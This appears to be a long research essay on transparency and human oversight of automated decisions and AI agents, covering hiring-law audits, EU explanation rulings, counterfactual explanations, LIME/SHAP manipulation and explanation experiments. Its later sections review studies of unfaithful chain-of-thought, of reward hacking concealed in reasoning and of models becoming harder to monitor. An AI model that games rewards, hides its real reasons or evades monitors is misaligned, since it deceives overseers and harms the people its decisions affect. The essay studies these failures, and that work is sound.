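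Experienced users take shortcuts too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers found agent-written code hard to review, and one way they coped was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The fruit-fly result would have passed that check because it fell within the test's tolerance.

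Passi, in *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem*, takes the strong position that effective human oversight of agents is currently infeasible, partly because their work is so hard to observe. As a remedy, Passi and Singh propose "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", in which the designer picks out the few signs that would reveal a failure while there is still time to act. The laboratory's lead researcher does something like this with a simple plot of a fly's two front legs. The two lines should alternate when the fly walks, and if they don't, something has already gone wrong with the data. For the expense agent, a comparable cue would be a list of refused bills whose dates would fall within the trip if the day and month were swapped.

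A reader of that list would spot the hotel bill at a glance, but only a designer who had already thought of the date problem would build the list. The leg plot has the same weakness. If the agent's labels slip by a single video frame, the plot still looks plausible even though every label is wrong. A short list of cues can't replace the full log, which someone will need when an unforeseen error turns up. Builders of multi-agent systems interviewed for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) disagreed about who should see what. One thought developers need the detail to find bugs while end users do better with summaries, and another wanted both groups to be able to follow the agents' communication step by step.

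A log normally stays with the user or the provider, so the people an agent deals with need an identifier, a label that marks a message, booking or website visit as the work of an agent and ideally links it to someone responsible. Joshi wrote in April 2025 that there was no standard way to distinguish agents' internet traffic from humans', so nobody could reliably track or audit what agents were doing, even when they overwhelmed a website or helped to commit fraud at scale. A hotel that receives forty bookings and forty cancellations in an hour cannot tell whether they came from one faulty agent or forty separate guests. But if every agent carried a label traceable to its user, websites could use it to track that person, and Joshi asks whether anyone could enforce such a scheme without undermining privacy, anonymity or free expression.

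### Disclosure to regulators, journalists and researchers

Defenders of transparency can accept most of these findings and reply that disclosure was never mainly for ordinary applicants. Regulators, journalists and researchers are trained to read technical material and can compare many cases. Andrada and colleagues point out that regulators may need different information from users, even when both are judging whether a system is trustworthy. Kroll and colleagues have doubts about transparency, but they provide perhaps the best argument for this reply. A person who examines only her own case cannot detect discrimination, because that requires comparing how different people were treated, and she has little reason to report a departure from the rules that worked in her favour.

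Experts still depend on what organisations choose to release. *SoK* (2023), a review of log-based transparency tools, cautions that even an honest party may select information to suit a narrative. Experts also need someone to act on what they find. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a 2023 work on disclosure by AI developers, argues that researchers who don't know an industry's practices can't describe its effects, let alone propose improvements. But it concedes that organisations often keep bad practices until the public or a government presses them to change.

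Local Law 144 offers a test of the reply, because an expert reader, the New York State Comptroller, did eventually intervene. The Comptroller, who is the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches, where the city's own department had found one. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city promised improvements. *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, warns employers of greater legal risk.

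This is a real correction, and it came from a public body with the time and expertise to check, as the defenders would predict. But it corrected the city's enforcement, and a promise to enforce a disclosure law better does not repair a hiring tool. It was also slow. The audit appeared in December 2025, almost two and a half years after the law took effect, which was too late to help an applicant who was rejected in the first months and needed a job.

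A disclosure duty can also change behaviour before anyone reads a report. *Null Compliance* describes one employer that said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply. Applicants for those jobs avoided any errors the tools would have made, but nobody outside the company knows whether the tools were biased or whether its human recruiters are any better.

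The reply works less well for personal agents. An auditor can find a pattern in a hiring tool's decisions about thousands of people, but one family's travel bookings are too few to show one. The provider could look for errors across all its users' logs, if its privacy terms allow that. Otherwise the only person likely to open the log is the user, who delegated the booking to save time.

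## Can a person affected by a decision use an explanation to challenge it?

An explanation of a single decision is supposed to help the person it concerns, whereas code, audits and logs mostly help experts. The leading judgment on what such an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, in a dispute that began with a phone contract costing €10 a month.

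### The Dun & Bradstreet case

An Austrian mobile phone operator turned down a customer, known in court papers as CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her too great a risk in an automated assessment. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had.

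The agency had told CK very little. It said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken the GDPR, and that decision became final. CK then asked the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, to make the agency comply. The city refused because it considered that the agency had done enough, although the agency had disclosed nothing new since losing the case.

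CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court had to decide what information the agency had to give her. The court's expert proposed that the agency disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also proposed giving CK a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

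On 27 February 2025, the judges held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how, and the complexity of the agency's system does not excuse it from explaining. The judges derived this right from the right to contest a decision.

The agency did not have to disclose its algorithm. Sending CK a complex formula, or describing every step of the calculation, would not meet the requirement for a concise and intelligible explanation. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the real assessment differed from the favourable one the agency had shown her, the agency had to explain the difference too.

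The Court ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. CK has a right to a true explanation, but she may therefore have to rely on the regulator or a court to check that it is true.

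SCHUFA, the German credit agency, welcomed the ruling as a help in making scores easier to understand, according to heise online's *ECJ*. It was also fighting four claims for explanations in Germany. On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent all four back to a court in Dresden. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that SCHUFA won the appeals but lost its general argument about trade secrets. If a score really decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other.

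*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a claimant who received a table of his scores from SCHUFA in October 2023. For inquiries from the same bank, the estimated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, with no explanation of the difference. Three years later, the Dresden court has to hear his case again, but the judges who sent it back made such claims easier to prove. According to Pfitzer, it can be enough that the refusal came soon after SCHUFA sent the score, so a claimant need not find out what happened inside the bank.

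The duty to explain still applies only after a refusal or a similar decision. The judges doubted whether the right covers the "base score" that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves, so someone who wants to find an error before applying for a loan may have no right to an explanation. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), warns that the judgments set a dangerous course.

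### Counterfactual explanations and a worked example

The Court's suggestion about different data closely resembles a proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted companies to offer counterfactual explanations even though they believed the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, a reading the Court has since rejected. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000 and would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000.

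A counterfactual explanation has the form: "The system returned score *p* because certain variables had the values *v*. With the values *v′* and everything else unchanged, it would have returned score *p′*." Ideally, *v′* is as close to *v* as possible. A lender giving such an explanation has to describe only how the result depends on facts about the applicant, not the millions of internal parts of the model. The applicant can use this information to understand the decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

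Wachter and colleagues make a good case for the second use. The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data, but a company may hold tens of thousands of items about a person and doesn't have to say which ones affected its decision. If the lender tells her the decision depended on her income, she knows to check the figure it has.

An invented lender shows where the method runs into trouble. It scores applicants as follows and lends to anyone with at least 60 points:

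Score = 2 × income in thousands of euros − 15 × missed payments + 5 × years at current address

An applicant earns €30,000, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for two years. She scores 60 − 15 + 10 = 55, so the lender refuses her. Any of three changes would have reversed the decision.

| What would have been different | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €32,500 | 65 − 15 + 10 | 60 |
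| A third year at the address | 60 − 15 + 15 | 60 |
| No missed payment | 60 − 0 + 10 | 70 |

All three explanations are true and faithful, but they are not equally useful to her. Suppose she never missed a payment and the lender's record is wrong. The third explanation would lead her to the error, but the first would give her nothing to dispute, since she does earn €30,000. A lender that wanted to avoid arguments could give her only the first without lying.

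Choosing the "closest" change does not solve this, because somebody has to decide whether €2,500 is a smaller change than a year or a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which would help here. But they leave how to measure distance, and what makes a set of counterfactuals sufficient, to later research. A real credit model may also have hundreds of variables instead of three.

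Even with the full set of explanations, she could not tell whether the weights are justified. A second lender might deduct 30 points for each missed payment and lend at 45 points. The same applicant would score 60 − 30 + 10 = 40, and the same three changes would get her the loan. The two lenders reach the same decision for anyone with one missed payment. They reach different decisions on someone with two missed payments, an income of €40,000 and two years at the same address, who scores 60 with the first lender and gets the loan, but scores 30 with the second and does not. Our applicant would get the same three explanations from both lenders, though the second deducts twice as many points for a missed payment.

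Wachter and colleagues also point out that counterfactuals have a different weakness as advice for the future, because changing one fact often changes others. If the applicant moves to another city for a job paying €32,500, her years at her address reset to zero. Her score falls to 65 − 15 + 0 = 50, which leaves her further from the loan than before.

### The burden on individuals and harm to groups

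Suppose that homeowners who apply to the first lender have typically lived at their address for six years, and renters for one. A typical homeowner would then score 25 points more than a typical renter with the same income and payment record, as much as an extra €12,500 of income would add. Every refused renter could receive a true explanation and find her data correct, but none would learn that the lender was turning away renters in large numbers. Wachter and colleagues concede that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for fairness or racial bias.

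The legal scholars Edwards and Veale argue in *Slave to the Algorithm?* that data protection law is generally mismatched to the harm, because it gives rights to individuals while the harm typically comes from how systems classify groups. One of their examples is Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of Google ads, which covered searches for 2,184 names on two websites. Names associated with Black people brought up more ads containing the word "arrest", and on one site they were 25 per cent more likely to bring up an ad suggesting an arrest record.

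It is unclear what Sweeney could have asked to have explained. She had only seen an advertisement, and Edwards and Veale doubt that a court would call this a decision that significantly affected her. One possible legal route to an explanation required her to show that the system had used data about her race, but she would have needed the explanation to find out what data it used.

Edwards and Veale's other objection is that explanations leave work to the people who receive them, most of whom lack the time, money and expertise to do it. They compare explanation to online consent, where people tick a box under a privacy policy they have not read and companies treat the tick as permission. A right to an explanation could become a similar formality, which they call the "transparency fallacy". In a later article, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they describe the danger as "an illusion of remedy".

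CK's case supports Edwards and Veale's point about the burden on individuals. Sixty-four months passed between her victory in the Federal Administrative Court and the ruling in Luxembourg, during which the phone contract would have cost her €640. Hardly anyone would litigate for so long over so little. But her case also produced a rule for every court in the EU. Twelve days after the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers to inform its members of it. A right that only a few people use can still improve how companies treat everyone else. Edwards and Veale's comparison with consent tends to obscure this. Here the right has improved the quality of explanations, but not yet the fairness of the scores.

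Edwards and Veale still see promise in explanation tools that let a person change the data about herself and see how the result changes. With such a tool, our applicant could find all three changes without relying on the lender to pick one, and she could enter a second missed payment to see how heavily it counts. Companies object that people would use these tools to game the system, but Edwards and Veale think this fear is overstated. They suspect that if a system works only while its logic is hidden, people with money have probably already found that logic out. Our applicant would still learn little about other applicants from the tool, because she cannot realistically imitate their data. For group harms, Edwards and Veale would have regulators and civil society organisations examine the whole system.

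### Explanations that hide the real reason

The hypothetical lender at least describes its formula accurately. Companies with more complex models often use separate software to generate explanations. Two of the most common tools, LIME and SHAP, make many altered copies of a person's record, run them through the model, and use the results to estimate how much each feature contributed to the decision.

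Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest company could defeat both explanation tools. They built models that decided only by race or only by gender, then disguised them so that the tools would produce innocent explanations. One model sorted 1,000 German loan applicants into good and bad customers purely by gender. In 91 per cent of test cases, LIME gave the most weight to the loan's instalments as a share of income, a reason that would seem sensible to an applicant. Another model used records of 6,172 defendants in Florida and labelled people high-risk purely by race. LIME ranked an irrelevant feature above race in every test case.

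SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. The disguise removed race from first place in SHAP's ranking of features in 84 per cent of the Florida cases, and gender in 85 per cent of the German ones. It also changed some of the German model's decisions, which matched those of the undisguised sexist model for only 80 per cent of applicants. By contrast, the models disguised against LIME discriminated as completely as before.

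These experiments show what a company could do if it set out to deceive, but they are not evidence that lenders do it. Defences have also improved. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the Florida experiment in *SHLIME* and found ways of combining the two tools that detect hidden bias substantially better than either tool alone.

Honest companies can also give misleading explanations. LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one that holds only near the applicant's own data. Wachter and colleagues show that the result can depend on the range the simple model covers, so a higher value may appear to raise the score over a narrow range but lower it over a wider one. They compare this to directing a driver north, where the right road depends on how far she is going because one that starts out north may later turn back.

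A refused applicant who has only her own letter cannot detect any of this. An auditor could expose the disguised gender model just by counting how many men and women it rated as good customers. A court that has obtained the company's material under the Dun & Bradstreet procedure could order the same count, and should not rely on LIME alone.

### The right to contest

Supporters of explanation can accept much of this criticism and reply that an explanation only has to give the affected person enough to start a challenge, which somebody else must then be obliged to answer. It doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong. The Court of Justice reasons similarly when it treats the right to contest a decision as the main purpose of the explanation.

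On this view, the applicant has to do much less than Edwards and Veale suppose. If she reads that a missed payment counted against her, she can send a bank statement showing that she paid, without knowing that the penalty was 15 points. The lender has the records and must investigate. If it claims trade secrecy, a regulator or judge can inspect what it won't show her. But she still has to know that a decision was made about her, and the explanation she receives has to mention the missed payment rather than her income.

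How much she gains depends on what counts as an answer. Wachter and colleagues found four possible readings of the GDPR's right to contest:

1. A person decides the case afresh and ignores the algorithm.
2. A person decides, taking the algorithm's assessment or her objections into account.
3. The algorithm decides again while a person checks the data and the processing.
4. The algorithm simply decides again.

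If the missed payment was an error, running the formula again with corrected data gives 70 points and she gets the loan. If she missed it because she was in hospital, the formula still gives 55, and only a person with the authority to depart from it can take the hospital stay into account. But Wachter and colleagues note that a fresh decision by a person is no longer "solely" automated, so if that person refuses her again, the GDPR's special protections don't apply to the second refusal.

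An obligation to answer also needs someone who can enforce it. The agency gave CK an inadequate explanation, and by 2019 a regulator and a court had sided with her. She still received nothing more because the city, which was supposed to make the agency provide a better explanation, declined to act on the judgment.

The EU has since linked explanation and review more closely for consumer credit. Under its 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer whose credit assessment involved automated processing can ask the lender for a clear explanation, put her view to a person, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. "Involved" is a much lower threshold than the GDPR's "solely", so she need not argue about how far a bank employee relied on the score. The rules are too new for anyone to know how often a review changes the result. A lender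 that confirms the missed payment can still refuse the loan, and the directive does not clearly require it to justify taking off 15 points.

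## Do explanations help users catch an AI system's mistakes?

A refused loan applicant can check a lender's claim that she missed a payment against her own bank statements. The user of an AI system usually has less to check an explanation against. A finance manager reviewing an AI agent's refusals of hotel expenses, for example, did not stay at the hotels and has to decide from the screen which refusals to trust. An explanation helps the manager catch mistakes only if it makes wrong refusals look different from right ones. Some researchers have run experiments on whether explanations do this, and others have tested whether the reasons an AI model gives are the real ones.

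### How explanations affect the user's decisions

When an AI is much better than a person at a task, anyone who follows it blindly will improve, so a study of that task cannot show that explanations help people notice errors. This problem affects studies that for years seemed to be good evidence that explanations help. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time on their own and 75 per cent of the time with an AI that gave its verdict and highlighted the words behind it. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI alone scored 87 per cent. They found the same pattern in studies of loan defaults and house prices.

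Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this highlighted the words that supported the answer. Participants judging reviews earned five cents for every correct answer and a bonus if they scored above 90 per cent, which they could not reach by copying the AI every time.

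People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent by themselves, 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation of the answer. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the tasks. But on beer reviews and logic questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the averages.

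An example with invented acceptance rates shows how the two effects can cancel out. A participant reads 50 reviews, and the AI gets 42 right and 8 wrong, as it did in the experiment.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the person accepts | 90% of 42 = 37.8 | 95% of 42 = 39.9 |
| Wrong answers the person rejects | 50% of 8 = 4 | 25% of 8 = 2 |
| Reviews judged correctly | 41.8 | 41.9 |

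Overall accuracy barely changes, but the person now catches half as many of the AI's mistakes. A company that tested its explanations only by overall accuracy would miss this decline.

Bansal and colleagues tried to fix this by also highlighting the evidence against the AI's answer, but only when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because someone who stops trusting an answer has to find the right one alone. Explanations written by one of the researchers did not do significantly better than the software's, so poor highlighting was probably not the main problem.

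Book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot these errors unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who saw a few blatant mistakes learned to rely on the AI less. They could learn this easily because they found out after every review whether they had been right. The finance manager gets no such feedback unless an employee complains.

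*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a broader review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found similar results after pooling 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in decision tasks, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Combinations tended to gain when the person was better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better.

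The experiments in that review predate today's agents, and a safeguard can be useful even if people and AI together don't outperform either alone. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this "synergy" from detecting errors. Suppose a tenant-screening system wrongly reports a criminal record for ten applicants. A reviewer who corrects six of those reports but wrongly clears eight applicants who do have records has lowered overall accuracy, because there are now twelve errors instead of ten. A housing authority might still want her to review the reports if it thinks a false record does more harm than a missed one.

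### When checking is cheap

Several researchers concluded from results like these that overreliance, meaning agreement with an AI when it is wrong, is a more or less fixed feature of human thinking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that it is often a choice about effort. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, and many people don't bother. For example, checking an AI's argument about a passage requires reading the passage, and checking its calorie count for each ingredient on a plate requires estimating the calories.

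Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort needed to check an AI's answer in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people followed wrong advice equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, they followed it less often with an explanation than with only the answer. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand. People also followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them more money.

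A simplified version of the argument is that a person checks an output when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *L* is what the person loses by accepting a wrong one, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose one in twenty of the expense agent's refusals is wrong, and each wrong refusal costs the manager €20 in complaints and extra work. The expected loss is €1 per refusal. If the manager's time costs €30 an hour, that justifies two minutes of checking. Opening the bill and looking up the trip takes four minutes, so the manager lets the refusals through. A note that shows the date as printed on the bill next to the dates of the trip cuts the check to fifteen seconds, and now it is worth doing.

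By the same calculation, this benefit can disappear as the agent improves. If only one refusal in two hundred is wrong, the expected loss falls to ten cents, which is worth twelve seconds of the manager's time. The manager then has a reason to skip even the good note, although some employees are still losing money. *L* includes only the manager's own losses, so an employee's €300 loss affects it only if she complains.

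These experiments suggest that an explanation helps when it makes it easier to check whether the AI is wrong. This is consistent with the cases where explanations failed as well as those where they helped. Highlighting the positive words in a beer review shows the reader why the AI called it positive, but she still has to read the rest to find out whether the reviewer changed his mind in the last sentence. If she reads only the highlighted words, the explanation saves her effort but makes her judgment less accurate.

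Mazes are close to the ideal case for catching mistakes, because finding the way out can take minutes but anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it runs into a wall. Many delegated decisions are harder to check. Suppose a system rejects a prospective tenant as likely to fall behind on rent and gives her income and her short time in her job as the main reasons. The landlord can confirm both facts with a phone call and still not know whether she would have paid. The explanation makes an error in the data easy to find, but it does almost nothing to expose an error of judgment, which may never come to light if she doesn't get the flat.

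### Explanations in AI-assisted code review

More recent evidence comes from software development, where people now spend much of their time checking work that AI has written or reviewed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine real changes to a collection of Python programs. An AI system running on OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended a decision on each. For three changes, participants saw only the recommendation. For three others, they also saw the AI's reasons, and for the remaining three, they saw the reasons and a detailed explanation attached to the relevant lines of code.

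| What participants saw | Average trust, out of 5 | Decisions that agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 68 of 102 (67%) |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 91 of 102 (89%) |
| Recommendation, reasons and detailed explanation | 3.99 | 79 of 102 (77%) |

Participants said they trusted the system most when it explained the most, but they followed it most often when it gave only its reasons. Gao and colleagues suggest that detail gives developers more to dispute. Every written comment that expressed doubt about the AI's reasoning came from the condition with detailed explanations. The drop in how often participants followed the system, from 89 to 77 per cent, may be due to chance, since it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also made a mistake in shuffling the tasks, so some code changes appeared more often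 in some conditions than in others.

All nine of the AI's recommendations matched what the project's maintainers had decided, so every disagreement with the AI was, by that standard, a human mistake. One participant overruled the AI after noticing that its argument seemed to contradict its verdict. Supporters of explanation hope for this kind of scrutiny, but here it produced the wrong answer. The experiment does not establish that detailed explanations made people more vigilant, and because it included no bad advice, it cannot show whether explanations help people catch any. Gao and colleagues propose a follow-up that mixes in flawed recommendations.

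Many participants must have skipped much of the explanation, which appeared only when they moved the cursor over a highlighted line. The reasons and the detailed explanation together averaged 793 words per change, for changes of fewer than 55 lines, and would take about three minutes and 18 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Participants spent an average of two minutes and 46 seconds on the whole task, including reading the code and writing down why they made their decision.

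People who skip the detail have to judge an answer by other signs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. A citation can make an error very easy to verify, but only for users who open it. For everyone else, it just makes the answer more convincing, as the highlighted words did in the beer reviews. Experienced developers took a similar shortcut with agents, reading an agent's plan and assuming that the agent would follow it.

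### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Trusting the plan works as a shortcut only if the agent's account of itself is true. In the code-review experiment, the AI wrote its reasons before its recommendation so that it would be less likely to pick a verdict first and justify it afterwards. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this order does not guarantee a faithful explanation, one that reports what really produced the decision.

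A faithful note about the misread date would lead the manager to the expense agent's mistake. But suppose the agent refused the hotel bill because the same employee had two earlier claims refused, while the reason given in the note is that the room cost more than the policy allows. The manager checks the price, finds that it is €5 over the limit, and confirms the refusal. The agent would have paid the same bill for another employee, but nothing in the note would reveal that.

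Modern language models usually write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not show how the model actually reached its answer, though a reader could easily assume it does. Researchers can't compare it directly with the model's real reasons, because nobody can read those from the billions of numbers inside the model. They can instead change something that should not matter, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

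In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations from GPT-3.5 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude mentioned cues that had biased the models' answers. In one test, they gave the model several worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A), then a new question. In another, the question included a remark that the user thought a particular answer was right. These cues led the models to wrong answers and reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations for these biased answers that the researchers read, only one mentioned the cue.

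The explanations changed to fit the answer. One question was whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen", a reference to the 18-yard box. Without the pattern of (A)s, the model called the sentence plausible and explained that the phrase belonged to football. With the pattern, it called the sentence implausible and wrote that the phrase was not common in football and probably came from another sport. A user who knew football would have spotted the error, but one who did not would have read a confident argument that never mentioned the pattern, which was the real cause of the answer.

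Those models had no special training in reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the exercise with two models that had such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to questions, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, which showed that it had used the hint. Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and R1's in 39 per cent. The reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer, so brevity was not the cause.

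In another experiment, the Anthropic team trained models in artificial settings that rewarded a particular wrong answer. The models learned to exploit this in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six settings the exploit appeared in their written reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time. This matters more for delegated decisions than the hints do, because the models were pursuing something their users would not have wanted and wrote ordinary-looking arguments for the result.

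### Faithfulness and monitorability

A hint or a rewarded answer is a simple cue that a model can follow without writing anything down. Defenders of written reasoning point out that models are less able to do this on harder tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several laboratories, relied on evidence that language models could do sophisticated reasoning in many steps only if they wrote it out. If so, an agent planning an elaborate fraud would have to write down at least some of the plan, even if its written reasoning left out many smaller influences.

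Written reasoning doesn't have to be complete to help users catch an AI system's mistakes. Researchers use "monitorability" for how well an observer can identify some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes two steps, from the model's internal computation to its written reasoning and from that reasoning to the monitor, each with its own limits. Suppose the expense agent writes that nobody looks at claims under €50 and then pays one without a receipt. That sentence reveals the misconduct even if other things also influenced the payment. A faithful record would still be useless to a monitor if it were written in abbreviations that no reader could follow.

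Reading a model's reasoning has worked well enough for developers to depend on it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that it can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only the model's actions and final outputs. This is the best evidence that an imperfect account of a system's reasoning can still be used to catch errors. The reader is usually another AI model, which can read thousands of pages, so the finance manager might benefit from the explanation without ever seeing it.

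*Chain of Thought Monitorability* also warned that the opportunity was fragile. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, it may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing its decisions. Even careful developers could cause a milder version of this. When they read the reasoning, find that a model is cheating in training and fix the loophole, they remove the kinds of cheating that the reasoning reveals, so hidden kinds are more likely to survive over many rounds of training. New designs that let models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words would further weaken the link between a model's written reasoning and its decisions.

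In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues studied two abilities that would make a model's reasoning less useful to a monitor. The first, solving problems without writing any reasoning, improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, which is the goal of the first and largest stage of training. Some changes to the model's architecture also improve it. The second, controlling what the written reasoning contains, can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, or with training on text written by other models.

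OpenAI rightly calls these abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, since a model that can leave something out of its reasoning may not do so. But it still expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Some of the methods that make models more capable also make written reasoning less necessary, so developers can't simply avoid them. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence for the link between better text prediction and unwritten reasoning, and calls for every leading laboratory to publish its own figures.

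The trend has already reached released products. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, in which the company acknowledges that the model's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening.

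Developers may be able to reverse some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning helps a reader predict its output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to get past one. It improved monitorability in all three models they tried it on. Other training had made these models' reasoning less informative, in one case by teaching the model to hide things from a monitor.

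That is encouraging, but reasoning can predict an output without giving its true cause. If the expense agent refuses claims because of the employee's record but always writes "the room is over the price limit" first, a reader of the reasoning can predict every refusal and will still be wrong about why. Bakker and Anwar's method also depends on the developer to apply it, because a user who doubts an agent's explanation cannot retrain the agent.

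The user can look for reasons that she can check without trusting the agent. She can test a route out of a maze however the AI found it, and she can check the date on a hotel bill. Faithfulness matters more when the user cares how the agent chose. Suppose a booking agent searches ninety hotels, picks the first on the list and explains that it is cheap and close to the conference. The user can confirm both in a minute, and the room may be fine, but she can't tell from the explanation whether the agent compared all ninety hotels or would have taken whichever one came first. She might find out by reversing the list and running the search again, a test much like the one Turpin and colleagues used, but in that time she could have chosen the hotel herself.

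## When can a person with the power to override use it?

Suppose the finance manager does spot a wrong refusal, with or without the help of the agent's explanation. As with any correction, the manager needs enough knowledge to be confident that it is wrong and enough time to act. The power to reverse it is usable only if three other conditions also hold:

- **Authority.** The company lets the manager pay the claim without asking anyone else.
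- **No penalty.** Reversing the agent does not count against the manager.
- **Reversibility.** The agent's action can still be undone, which is true of a refusal but often not of a payment to a fraudster.

The penalty for overriding can be as small as extra paperwork. Suppose confirming a refusal takes ten seconds, while reversing one means filling in a form for six minutes. A manager with 400 refusals to review could confirm them all in 67 minutes. If 40 are wrong, filling in the forms to reverse them would take four hours.

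Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they observed put most of their effort into giving users ways to intervene, and less into helping them know when to intervene. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done, but users who can't tell what an agent is doing don't know when to pause it.

### Before the system acts

Passi and Singh use the term "steering" for a user shaping an agent's work in advance. The user can set limits, such as which folders the agent may open or how much it may spend, and give guidance, such as corrections to its plan. Steering can prevent mistakes that someone would otherwise have to catch later.

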